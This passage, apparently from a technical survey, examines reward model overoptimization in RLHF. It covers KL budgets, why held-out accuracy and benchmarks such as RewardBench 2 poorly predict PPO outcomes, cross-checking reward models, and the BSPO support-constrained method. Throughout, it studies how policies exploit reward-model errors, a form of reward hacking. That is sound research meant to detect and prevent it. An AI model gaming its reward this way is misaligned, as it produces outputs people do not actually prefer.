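The peak is at 7.4 nats if a/b is 2 and at 20 nats if a/b is 2.5. In their experiments, a was nearly the same for all reward model sizes but b was smaller for larger reward models, so the peak came later. The optimization method matters too, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how win rates change with KL under methods such as DPO. The shape of the curve seems to carry over between settings better than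 the constants do.

The peak stayed in almost the same place when Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, but both policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

The same KL limit can allow different amounts of change depending on the reference. Suppose one reference produces a response that the reward model overrates once in 10,000 times, and another produces it once in 100 times. Raising the response's probability to one half takes 3.9 nats of KL from the first reference but only 1.6 from the second. A limit of 3 nats would therefore prevent a policy from reaching that probability with the first reference but not with the second.

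The amount of feedback matters as well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that point more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes a more precise relationship. In its theoretical model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With m comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

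σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pm)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further KL cannot increase the maximum gain, because the labels do not contain enough information to choose better responses. Ten times as many comparisons would increase the useful budget by only about 2.3 nats.

The accompanying experiments again used matched data. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the reference, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled pairs of them. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select or reweight the reference's responses to 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √(log m) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score. Using log m instead explained 99.0%, so the fits do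 not establish the square root, but growth proportional to m or √m fitted much worse.

These experiments measured how high the gold score could go, so the recommended KL budget comes from the theory. The researchers also did not train any policies with reinforcement learning. But if the relationship they describe holds even roughly, the same reference can have different useful KL budgets for two reward models that differ only in the number of training comparisons.

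## What a reward model's validation score covers

Before training against a reward model, developers usually measure its accuracy on test pairs. The pairs come either from their own feedback data, in which case ν equals μ, or from a public benchmark, where other people chose ν.

### Held-out pairs

Accuracy on a random held-out sample of the feedback estimates accuracy on μ. With 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 74%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. This accuracy is an average, so it can hide large differences between parts of the data. Bai and colleagues trained their final preference model on all three stages of their feedback. Its accuracy was 74% on held-out pairs from the original models, 70% on pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% on pairs from later RLHF policies. They attribute the decline to the later responses being better and therefore harder to tell apart.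 A pooled figure would overstate the model's accuracy on text that a policy produces late in training.

Held-out accuracy is also insensitive to rare faults. The reward model in the earlier example gives tables 5 points too many. If 1 in 10,000 labelled responses contains a table, 1,000 held-out pairs have an 82% chance of containing none. If one table does appear, it can change the measured accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the standard error. The developer would need about 30,000 test responses for a 95% chance of including at least one table, and would then have to notice it.

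Collecting more pairs is not always enough, because accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher. Suppose that tables and prose are equally good, and that the reward model is right on 75% of pairs in which both responses have the same format. In a mixed pair it always picks the table, so it is right half the time. Its accuracy then depends on how many pairs are mixed:

| Source of both responses | Share of tables | Mixed pairs | Accuracy | Mean error of the score |
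|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback data | 0.01% | 0.02% | 75% | 0.0005 |
| Reference | 10% | 18% | 70.5% | 0.5 |
| Policy with β = 2.28 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 2.5 |
| Policy with β = 1.25 | 86% | 24% | 69% | 4.3 |

The reward model scores the last policy's responses 3.8 points higher on average than the reference's, although they are no better. It is still about as accurate on pairs of the policy's responses as on pairs of the reference's. Pairing a response from the policy with one from the reference would reveal this error, because the reward model would score the policy's response higher 88% of the time, while labellers would prefer it half the time.

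### Public benchmarks

A benchmark score measures accuracy on the benchmark's own prompts and responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users of AI models. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses. A typical item has one good response and three bad ones, so guessing is right 25% of the time. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. Each domain counts for a sixth of the final score, although their sizes range from 102 to 495 prompts.

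Many of the bad responses are artificial. For some factuality items, the team instructed a model to insert subtle errors, and for the on-topic items it had a model answer a slightly altered question. Reward models were worse at detecting errors that language models made unprompted than at detecting the inserted ones. A policy in training makes unprompted errors, so a benchmark built only from inserted ones would be too easy.

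In a separate experiment with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked text from the language model they were built on, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This held for reward models trained on either of two preference datasets. A pool dominated by one family of models would therefore favour reward models from the same family.

An outside test set can reveal errors that held-out pairs miss. Bai and colleagues tested their preference model on comparisons that researchers had written by hand, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. In three cases it was confidently wrong. The worst was a question about how American presidential elections work, where it strongly preferred a fluent answer with subtle mistakes to an honest admission of ignorance. The team suspected that the model misjudged the human-written answer because its training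 data contained only model-generated responses.

### RewardBench 2 scores and PPO training

Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict a reward model's usefulness. For prompts from seven evaluations of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, they drew 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the supervised model from the Tulu 3 project. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the average quality of the selected responses at 0.87. Best-of-16 selection stays close to the model that generated the responses, so this is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts how well a reward model works close to that model.

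The team then used each of 17 reward models to train the same supervised model with PPO, using β = 0.05 and prompts from the Tulu preference data. Before PPO, the supervised model averaged 54.1 on nine evaluation tasks. For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint across several training settings.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
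| Built on Tulu models, feedback includes the Tulu data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on the Tulu SFT model, some labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on the Tulu SFT model, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The best-of-16 and PPO averages cover different sets of tasks, so their levels are not comparable.

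A very low benchmark score was a useful warning, since the worst reward model, at 6.1, produced a policy far below the starting point. Among the nine reward models in the first row, however, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy's score. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. A Tulu model trained by DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3.

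The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at selecting from the starting policy's samples. But they were worse training signals than every reward model in the first row, and one of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Repeating those runs with a weaker penalty (β = 0.0325) did not eliminate the difference. The Llama-based models also scored high on three other benchmarks, including the original RewardBench, so the problem is not specific to RewardBench 2.

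Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

### Possible causes of the weak runs

The team calls the Llama-based reward models "off-policy", a term that usually describes data from a model other than the policy. Here it refers to the language model on which the team built the reward model, not the source of the labelled responses. The two starting points, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, also both derive from the same pretrained Llama model.

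One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the starting model. A Llama-based reward model learned from the Tulu preference data alone, as did six of the nine successful ones. Two of those six also used the same learning rate and a single pass through the data:

| Built on | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
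| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

All three cases used the same feedback, reference policy and source of training prompts, so a gap between the reference policy and the feedback cannot by itself explain why the first reward model did worse. The gap could still have contributed if the reward models extrapolated differently to responses missing from the feedback.

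The two runs with Skywork data are harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch in prompts, because these reward models were trained on Skywork data while the policy was trained on Tulu prompts. But the datasets also differ in their responses and labels. They have different judges, some Tulu pairs include responses from the reference policy, and the Skywork set is less than a third as large. Adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data, with the same starting model, learning rate and number of passes, raised the trained policy's score from 58.5 to 60.4, and any of these differences could explain the gain. Unlike the Llama-based reward models, the Skywork ones were also mediocre at best-of-16 selection, so some of their weakness was visible before policy training.

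Optimization is another possible cause. Best-of-16 selection depends only on the order of the scores, while PPO also depends on their size. Multiplying every score by 0.01 would not change which responses best-of-16 selects. With β = 0.05, however, a 1-point lead would become a 0.01-point lead, which multiplies the optimal policy's odds by only 1.2 instead of 485 million. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) cites an earlier result by several of the same researchers that when a reward model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, the training objective is almost flat and the policy improves slowly. Ranking accuracy does not detect this problem because it, too, depends only on the order of the scores.

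The team reported each run's best checkpoint, so a policy that improved and later deteriorated, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, would still show a gain. The best checkpoints of the Llama-based runs were only 0.4 to 2.3 points above the starting policy, so these policies either barely improved or started to deteriorate early. A flat objective could explain the lack of improvement, while scoring errors that the policy exploited almost immediately could explain early deterioration. One such error may be the reward model's slight preference for text from its own model family, which could have rewarded the policy for imitating Llama's style, but nobody has tested this explanation.

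These runs are good evidence that neither a reward model's benchmark score nor its success at selecting among the starting policy's samples reliably transfers to training, but they aren't evidence that the gap between the reference policy and the feedback data caused the failure. Testing that would require reward models that share a starting model, prompts and labellers but differ in the source of the labelled responses.

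### Benchmark scores and training outcomes in other experiments

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, judged trained policies by human votes instead of task scores. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Before this training, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response the reward model scored highest became the preferred response and another of the 16 became the rejected one. They then trained the copy on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the results.

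The best policy scored 1216 on the site's rating scale and the untrained model scored 1178, a gap that corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. One of those four was trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

All nine reward models had done well on the original RewardBench, but those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies. The team's own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), predicted policy quality much better, with a correlation of 0.77. PPE includes 16,038 human votes on responses from 20 models, and accuracy on individual votes was the best single predictor. Accuracy in ranking the 20 models overall had almost no predictive value. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category of prompts was a better predictor than its average accuracy, and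 Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any category.

So a test on other models' responses can sometimes predict training outcomes. But with only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the team compared many measures before choosing the best. The team also chose only reward models that did well on RewardBench, which narrowed the range of scores and could have weakened or distorted the benchmark's relationship with training outcomes. DPO trained on a fixed set of responses from the starting model, so the reward models never scored text from a policy that had moved away from that model.

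PPE also contains answers with known correctness, including 32 answers per prompt from the same model. On coding problems, many reward models showed overoptimization even within those 32, with the share of correct picks beginning to fall as the number of answers to choose from increased. Frick and colleagues compare the shift from best-of-N selection to the shift under PPO. However, best-of-32 selection produces a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats, far less than that of the final summarization policies of Stiennon and colleagues.

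A reward model's accuracy can be a poor predictor of how much a policy improves, even when the test uses the training prompts. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, using a simple policy gradient method. They treated the score of another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true measure of improvement. The correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 for every language model, and sometimes negative. The team measured accuracy on the training prompts, so new prompts cannot explain this result.

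Their theory suggests this is partly because some scoring errors do no harm. If a bad response scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes it rarer, even if its score is too high relative to some other response. The team devised a version of accuracy that does not count such mistakes. It usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations were also below 0.4.

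Some reward errors even help training. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the initial policy was much more likely to produce the mediocre response than the best one, training with these correct rewards got stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. Lowering its reward to −1 let the policy go straight to the best response.

Shang and colleagues also prove a result that limits the danger from rare faults. Suppose that the reward model is wrong only on a set of responses with total probability p under the starting policy, and that its largest error is Δ. Training for time T with the faulty scores and with the true ones then gives policies whose total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities) is at most ε, as long as

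p ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T))

where B is the size of the largest feature vector that the policy uses to represent a response. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients. The intuition is that a response contributes to the update in proportion to its current probability, so one that the policy almost never produces has little influence.

This qualifies the earlier argument that a small KL permits a policy to make a rare response common, because training may never produce such a policy. But the guarantee is weak. With B, T and Δ all equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, p must be below about one in a million, and doubling T lowers the limit to about 4 in 100 billion. More importantly, p is the probability under the starting policy, not in the feedback. In the example with tables, p is 0.1, so the theorem would not protect against a fault that a held-out test would probably miss.

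### Checking one reward model with another

In 2022, Bai and colleagues tried a way to detect overoptimization without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then optimized policies against the first model and used the second only to score the results. The second model serves as a test set, except that it can score any response the policy writes.

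The two models' scores were close at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the first model's scores continued to rise above the second's, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the first. Larger preference models were more robust to optimization than smaller ones.

The test detects errors that depend on how the comparisons were split. If labellers happened to prefer answers with a particular opening phrase in the first half but not in the second, only the first model would learn to reward the phrase. The test does not detect errors common to both models. The models can share errors because the same crowdworkers labelled both halves under the same instructions, and the prompts and responses came from the same sources. If neither half contains a table, both models have to extrapolate when scoring one, and they may well extrapolate in the same way. Bai and colleagues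 acknowledge that the test is inconclusive for this reason.

A simple model shows how much the test can miss. Write the two scores as

r₁ = q + s + u₁ and r₂ = q + s + u₂

where q is true quality, s is an error that both models share, and u₁ and u₂ are separate errors. Suppose all four are independent and normally distributed. Selecting responses with a high r₁ raises the averages of q, s and u₁ in proportion to their variances, and leaves u₂ unchanged. The first model then overestimates quality by the average of s + u₁, but the gap between the two models is only the average of u₁. If s and u₁ have the same variance, the gap reveals half of the overestimate. If s has nine times the variance of u₁, it reveals a tenth. Close agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right, whereas a growing gap is good evidence that something has gone wrong.

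### Labels on the policy's own responses

The most direct test is to have people judge what the policy writes. Bai and colleagues saved versions of their policy at several points in training and asked crowdworkers to compare them. The later versions won considerably less often than the preference model's scores implied.

The preference model's errors explain only part of this discrepancy. During training, the policy added a single reply to a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' test, the versions being compared had also written the earlier replies. When the team used the preference model to score the conversations from that test, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. A preference model can therefore look less reliable than it is if its predictions are compared with human judgements of different conversations.

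Bai and colleagues also used a check that requires no new labels: they compared the scores of the policy's responses with those of the labelled responses. In an early run, the policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the labelled data, where there were few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. This check can show that a policy's scores have left the range covered by the test data, but it can miss responses unlike any labelled one, because they can still get ordinary scores.

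Labels are easy to get when a program can check the answers. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The evaluator was a much larger language model, adapted to output the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the official solution. Each run lasted 100 steps and produced 25,600 answers. They checked every answer against the answer key but used the results for training only in a comparison run. The checks showed how accurate the evaluator was on the policy's own responses as the policy changed.

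The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar predicted probabilities and comparing each group's average prediction with its share of correct answers. The average difference was 0.074 for the first judge and 0.141 for a second judge, which used the ordinary next-token probabilities of the same underlying model. They had calibrated both judges on 1,024 answers from four other models and then kept them fixed, so the first judge's calibration carried over fairly well to a policy it had not seen. Its average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, with no sign of overoptimization. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key.

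The judge's probabilities were less accurate on harder problems. In another run, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong at the start. The judge gave its answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked answers well, giving a correct answer the higher probability in 89% of random pairings with an incorrect one, so a test of ranking alone would have missed most of the overestimate.

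A change in the base rate probably explains part of the error. About 36% of the calibration answers were correct. If the judge's evidence were equally informative on the hard problems, the lower rate there would divide the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so a stated probability of 50% should have been 27%. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. In their test on coding answers, a similar correction lowered the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

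Their data contain another case in which a benchmark and a test on individual answers give different rankings. The evaluator was right on 85% of RewardBench 2 items, compared with 89% for a leading conventional reward model. But on individual sampled answers from PPE, the evaluator scored a correct answer above an incorrect one in 81% of random pairings, compared with 71% for the conventional reward model.

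The training study used one policy, one subject and a single run for each reward. Its method also requires an answer key, and a developer who has one for the training problems can use it as the reward instead of a learned evaluator. For essays, advice or long conversations, people have to supply the labels.

Labellers may not need to supply many labels. If the policy writes tables in a tenth of its responses, a random sample of 29 responses has a 95% chance of including one. The same chance requires a sample of 30,000 from the feedback data, where tables are rarer. It takes about 400 comparisons to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, how often the evaluator agrees with labellers. But the labellers must be able to recognize the fault, and their labels apply only to the version of the policy that wrote the responses. A later version may produce a different fault, so the developer has to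 keep sampling as training continues.

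## Keeping the policy within the feedback data

An alternative to labelling the policy's responses throughout training is to stop the policy from writing text unlike what labellers saw. Dai, Chen and colleagues propose the most direct version, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. BSPO checks each token the policy writes against a model of the labelled responses. If that model gives the token almost no probability, BSPO assigns it the lowest possible value.

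The "support" of a distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability. A support constraint forbids the policy from producing anything outside the support of the data but allows any output within it, however rare that output is in the data.

### Distance and membership

A KL ball, the set of policies within a given KL of the reference, can include policies that stray from the feedback data and exclude policies that stay within it. The earlier reference writes a table in a tenth of its answers, although the feedback contains almost none. Suppose it also uses numbered steps once in 10,000 answers, while 30% of the labelled responses do so. A policy that writes tables half the time is 0.51 nats from the reference. A policy that uses numbered steps 30% of the time, prose otherwise and never a table is 2.2 nats away. A limit of 1 nat admits the first policy and excludes the second,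 though the reward model was trained on plenty of numbered steps and hardly any tables. Any limit wide enough for the second policy also admits the first.

Fine-tuning the reference on preferred responses moves the centre of the KL ball toward the data, which makes the constraint less loose. The constraint would still be tight, because KL depends on how common each response is. Suppose the feedback model gives an excellent response to some prompt a probability of 1% and a mediocre one 99%. The reward model correctly scores the excellent response 1 point higher, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy under a KL penalty toward the feedback model would give the excellent response only 6.9% of the time. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a support-constrained alternative in which scores alone determine the proportions among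 supported actions. With the same β, that policy would give the excellent response 88% of the time.

Research on offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded actions, raises two objections to methods that keep the policy close to those actions. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that penalizing divergence from the recorded behaviour may fail to keep the policy away from unrecorded actions. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that matching the probabilities of recorded actions is too restrictive in most cases.

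### How BSPO works

Dai and colleagues first build a model of the feedback data. They keep the next-token output layer that a reward model normally loses and add the score layer beside it, so that one network has two output heads. They train it on the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus 0.01 times the average of −log μ(a|s) over the labelled text, where μ(a|s) is the probability that the next-token head gives to token a after the prompt and previous tokens s. (The paper writes β for this distribution.) The two-headed models ranked held-out pairs about as well as standard reward models of the same size. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) had already kept the language head for a different reason, which was that training on text generation made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

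A token is supported if μ(a|s) > 0, and a response is supported only if every token in it is. One unsupported token disqualifies even a long response, because each later token is conditioned on it.

Finally, the method changes how training values tokens. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward that the policy can expect after adding token a to text s. Reinforcement learning usually estimates it by repeatedly applying the Bellman operator, which replaces the current estimate with the immediate reward plus the estimated value of what follows:

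(T Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E_{a′∼π}[Q(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the text after adding a, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. BSPO uses this operator for supported tokens and overrides it for the rest:

- (T_μ Q)(s, a) = (T Q)(s, a) if μ(a|s) > 0
- (T_μ Q)(s, a) = Q_min otherwise

Q_min = r_min/(1 − γ) is the discounted total from receiving the lowest possible reward, r_min, at every step, so no token's true value can be lower.

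### What the theorems guarantee

Dai and colleagues prove that, for any policy, applying T_μ repeatedly converges to a single set of values. Unsupported tokens end at exactly Q_min, while supported tokens end between Q_min and their ordinary value, because a supported token may lead to an unsupported one. For example, if a token is followed half the time by an unsupported token with a value of −15, and otherwise by text with a value of 2, its own value is about −6.5.

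This side effect disappears once the policy is supported. In the idealized algorithm, each update switches the policy to the token with the highest value, so the policy is supported after one update. From then on, supported tokens have their ordinary values, and performance rises with each update until the policy is the best of all supported policies.

The theorem guarantees that training finds the best supported policy, where "best" means scored highest by the reward model, because that score is the only reward in the proof. Whether people would like that policy's answers depends on how accurate the scores are within the support.

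The operator and most of the theorems appeared two years earlier in offline reinforcement learning. In *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested their operator on a small maze. They recorded 10,000 random moves and deleted every rightward move from one corner region. Ordinary training greatly overestimated the value of the missing moves and performed poorly. The support-based method found the best route that used only recorded moves, which is the best result such a method can achieve. This route was worse than the true best route, which used the deleted moves.

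### From zero probability to a threshold

A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a test for nonzero probability would pass every token. Dai and colleagues instead count a token as supported if μ(a|s) exceeds a threshold ε, which they set to 0.0001. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same technique. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, thresholds of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ all prevented overoptimization. Improvement was slower at 10⁻³, perhaps because the test rejected ordinary tokens, and at 10⁻⁷, perhaps because it accepted too many strange ones.

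BSPO combines the modified values with PPO. The critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the value of the text so far, learns a value of −15 for any text whose last token is unsupported. When the lowest reward was −10, settings from −10 to −25 gave similar results. The published algorithm uses this support test alongside the usual KL penalty toward the reference.

How strongly the critic's low value discourages a token depends on another PPO setting, λ. PPO scores a token by adding the change in value at that token to the later changes, each weighted down by a further factor of λ. Suppose the value is 2 throughout a text except just after one unsupported token, where it is −15, and that γ is 1. The value falls by 17 at that token and rises by 17 at the next, so the token's net penalty is 17(1 − λ), which is 0.85 at λ = 0.95, a common choice, and zero at λ = 1. The paper's table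 of settings omits both λ and the KL coefficient, which anyone repeating the work would need.

### Accuracy on supported and unsupported responses

To check that support predicts accuracy, Dai and colleagues collected the responses that a policy wrote during ordinary PPO training. They paired each with the initial model's response to the same prompt and asked whether the reward model and the gold model preferred the same one. They ran this three times with different random seeds:

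| Run | Agreement when the response was supported | Agreement when it was unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% |

Agreement on supported responses was close to the reward model's accuracy on held-out feedback. On unsupported responses, it was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the share of these responses grew as training continued. The paper's main text reports only the first of three runs, which has the widest gap between the two groups. The average gap across all three runs is 14 points.

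The result is good evidence that the test identifies responses on which the reward model is unreliable, but weaker evidence that unsupported tokens are the reason. Unsupported responses were more common late in training, after the policy had been optimized for longer against the reward model's errors. They were probably also longer. If each token has a 0.2% chance of being unsupported, a response has an 18% chance of containing at least one at 100 tokens and a 63% chance at 500, and PPO pushed responses toward the maximum length. Comparing responses of similar length from the same stage of training would separate the effect of unsupported tokens from the effects of length and training stage.

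The gold model was trained on the same public dataset that supplied the reward model's prompts and responses, so it too may be unreliable on text unlike that dataset. Low agreement between the two models shows that they extrapolate differently, but the experiment treats the gold model as correct by definition.

### Training results

The main experiments use Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, as the starting policy. The gold model, built on Llama 3 8B, was trained on 57,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many language models. It then relabelled 30,000 pairs to train reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The reference policy's distribution therefore differs from that of the feedback data.

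Dai and colleagues compared BSPO with five other ways of training:

- PPO with no KL penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- constrained PPO, which holds the reward model's score near the point where earlier runs began to deteriorate
- an ensemble of four reward models that uses the lowest of their scores
- the same ensemble using the average score minus a penalty for disagreement

With all three reward model sizes, BSPO's gold score rose throughout training and ended highest. Most of the other methods showed overoptimization. The ensembles' four members differed only in random seed, and Dai and colleagues suggest that all four could overrate the same unfamiliar response. Constrained PPO kept the reward model's score near its target, but the gold score continued to change. As overoptimization set in, the number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply under the traditional methods but stayed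 low under BSPO.

They also ran PPO with several KL coefficients and plotted the gold score against KL. The KL-penalized policies improved steadily only close to the reference, while BSPO kept improving at distances where those policies had begun to deteriorate. The paper shows this comparison as curves and gives no figures in nats, so other teams can't take a KL limit from it.

A further test replaced the gold model with GPT-4o as a stand-in for human judges. The reward model for this test was a 7-billion-parameter model built on Alpaca-7B, with 82.94% accuracy on held-out pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each policy to the original Alpaca-7B:

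| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with no KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Judging from the published fractions, the test set had about 250 prompts, which would give each figure a standard error of about 3 percentage points. BSPO's lead over the original model is too large to be due to chance, but PPO's decline could be due to chance. The comparison omits PPO with a KL penalty, the most important baseline for choosing between penalizing distance from the reference policy and keeping the policy within the feedback data.

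BSPO also beat DPO in 74% of comparisons. DPO trains only on the labelled pairs, so this suggests that the policy benefits from exploring new text, though the two methods differ in many other ways. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 comparisons from another dataset, AlpacaFarm, PPO and the lowest-score ensemble deteriorated earlier than before, while BSPO again did not deteriorate.

### Token support and familiarity

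The support test checks one token at a time, so it can pass a response that, as a whole, is unlike any in the feedback data. For example, the feedback might contain many confident medical answers and many questions about tax, but no confident answers about tax. A fluent, confident and wrong answer about tax could then pass the test because each of its tokens is supported, even though the reward model was not trained on any such answer.

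*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) studied perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are on average, as a way to detect unfamiliar text. A summarization model trained on one news dataset assigned lower perplexity to text from another news dataset than to text from its own. BSPO looks for individual improbable tokens, so it can catch an odd word that an average would hide. But fluent text on an unfamiliar subject may contain no improbable tokens, so BSPO could miss it.

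Unfamiliar prompts raise the same difficulty. The second head predicts the next token for any prompt, even of a kind no labeller saw, and a capable language model will rate many continuations as plausible. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for some prompts there may be no response on which the reward model is reliable. The test cannot detect such prompts, because it checks only whether a token is likely given the prompt.

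The test also rejects ordinary text. Rare names and numbers are the most likely to be rejected, since the probability may be split among many equally good options, leaving each below the threshold. Suppose that, at each step, the tokens below the threshold together have 0.1% of μ's probability. A 500-token response drawn from μ itself would then have a 39% chance of containing at least one such token and counting as unsupported.

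The reward model's score for an unsupported response can still be right. *GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, notes that an imperfect reward does no harm where it ranks two samples in the right order. In the experiment with PPO responses, the reward model agreed with the gold model on about 60% of the unsupported ones, but BSPO gives them all the minimum value.

In a simplified setting, Shang and colleagues found that scoring a response too low usually does no harm unless that response is the best one available. BSPO should therefore lose little when good supported answers exist. But if the best answer is one that no earlier model wrote, such as a better method of proof, the penalty steers the policy away from it.

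### Errors in the model of the feedback

The second head's output is only an estimate of μ. Mao and colleagues, in their work on value regularization, warned against using a threshold to decide which actions are supported, because this requires extremely precise probability estimates, which are hardest to get for actions missing from the data. Their method evaluates the behaviour model only at recorded actions. BSPO has to evaluate its behaviour model on whatever the policy generates, including the text that the head's training data covers least.

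Dai and colleagues rely on the skill of pretrained language models at predicting tokens. That is reasonable, since these models were trained to predict the next token, but the skill may also make it harder to tell which text the feedback data covers. The head starts with knowledge of text far beyond the feedback, so it can give a token a fair probability because it is normal English, even if labellers never saw anything like it. The smallest reward model is built on GPT-2, which splits text into different tokens from Alpaca-7B, and the paper does not explain how the probabilities carry over.

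In the earlier example, suppose that every table answer opens with the same token and that μ gives this token a probability of 0.0001. At the default threshold, the token just fails the test, and BSPO discourages tables. At a threshold of 10⁻⁵, it passes, and the extra penalty no longer applies. If β is 2.28, the optimal policy then again writes tables half the time, and its scores are 2.5 points too high on average. Both thresholds worked well in the published experiments, but the choice between them can determine whether BSPO penalizes a particular reward model error.

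A token just above the threshold can also become nearly 10,000 times as common under the policy as in the data. These factors multiply over several tokens, so the support test puts no useful limit on the coverage coefficient. A kind of response that appeared only once in the feedback passes the test as easily as one that appeared thousands of times.

### Wrong labels inside the data

Whether a response is supported depends on the text in the feedback data, not on the labels. Confident wrong answers that labellers preferred to correct ones are therefore well within the support, and BSPO does not lower their high scores. Even on supported responses, the reward model disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time.

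Dai and colleagues tested label noise by corrupting 15% of the labels for the 1.1-billion-parameter reward model. All the methods earned lower gold scores, and BSPO still avoided overoptimization. But random noise is easier to handle than a consistent bias. If 15% of labels flip at random, a response that labellers would have preferred 80% of the time still wins 71% of its comparisons, so with enough data the reward model learns the right order. A consistent bias reverses the order, and more data only reinforces the wrong order. Dai and colleagues state that their method assumes a well-trained reward model.

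### Related methods

In *BPO*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) also centre the constraint on the source of the data, by keeping the policy close to the "behavior LLM" that generated the training samples. This corrects the choice of reference policy, but the constraint still penalises distance from it, so a response that the behavior LLM rarely generated incurs a large penalty even if labellers rated it highly.

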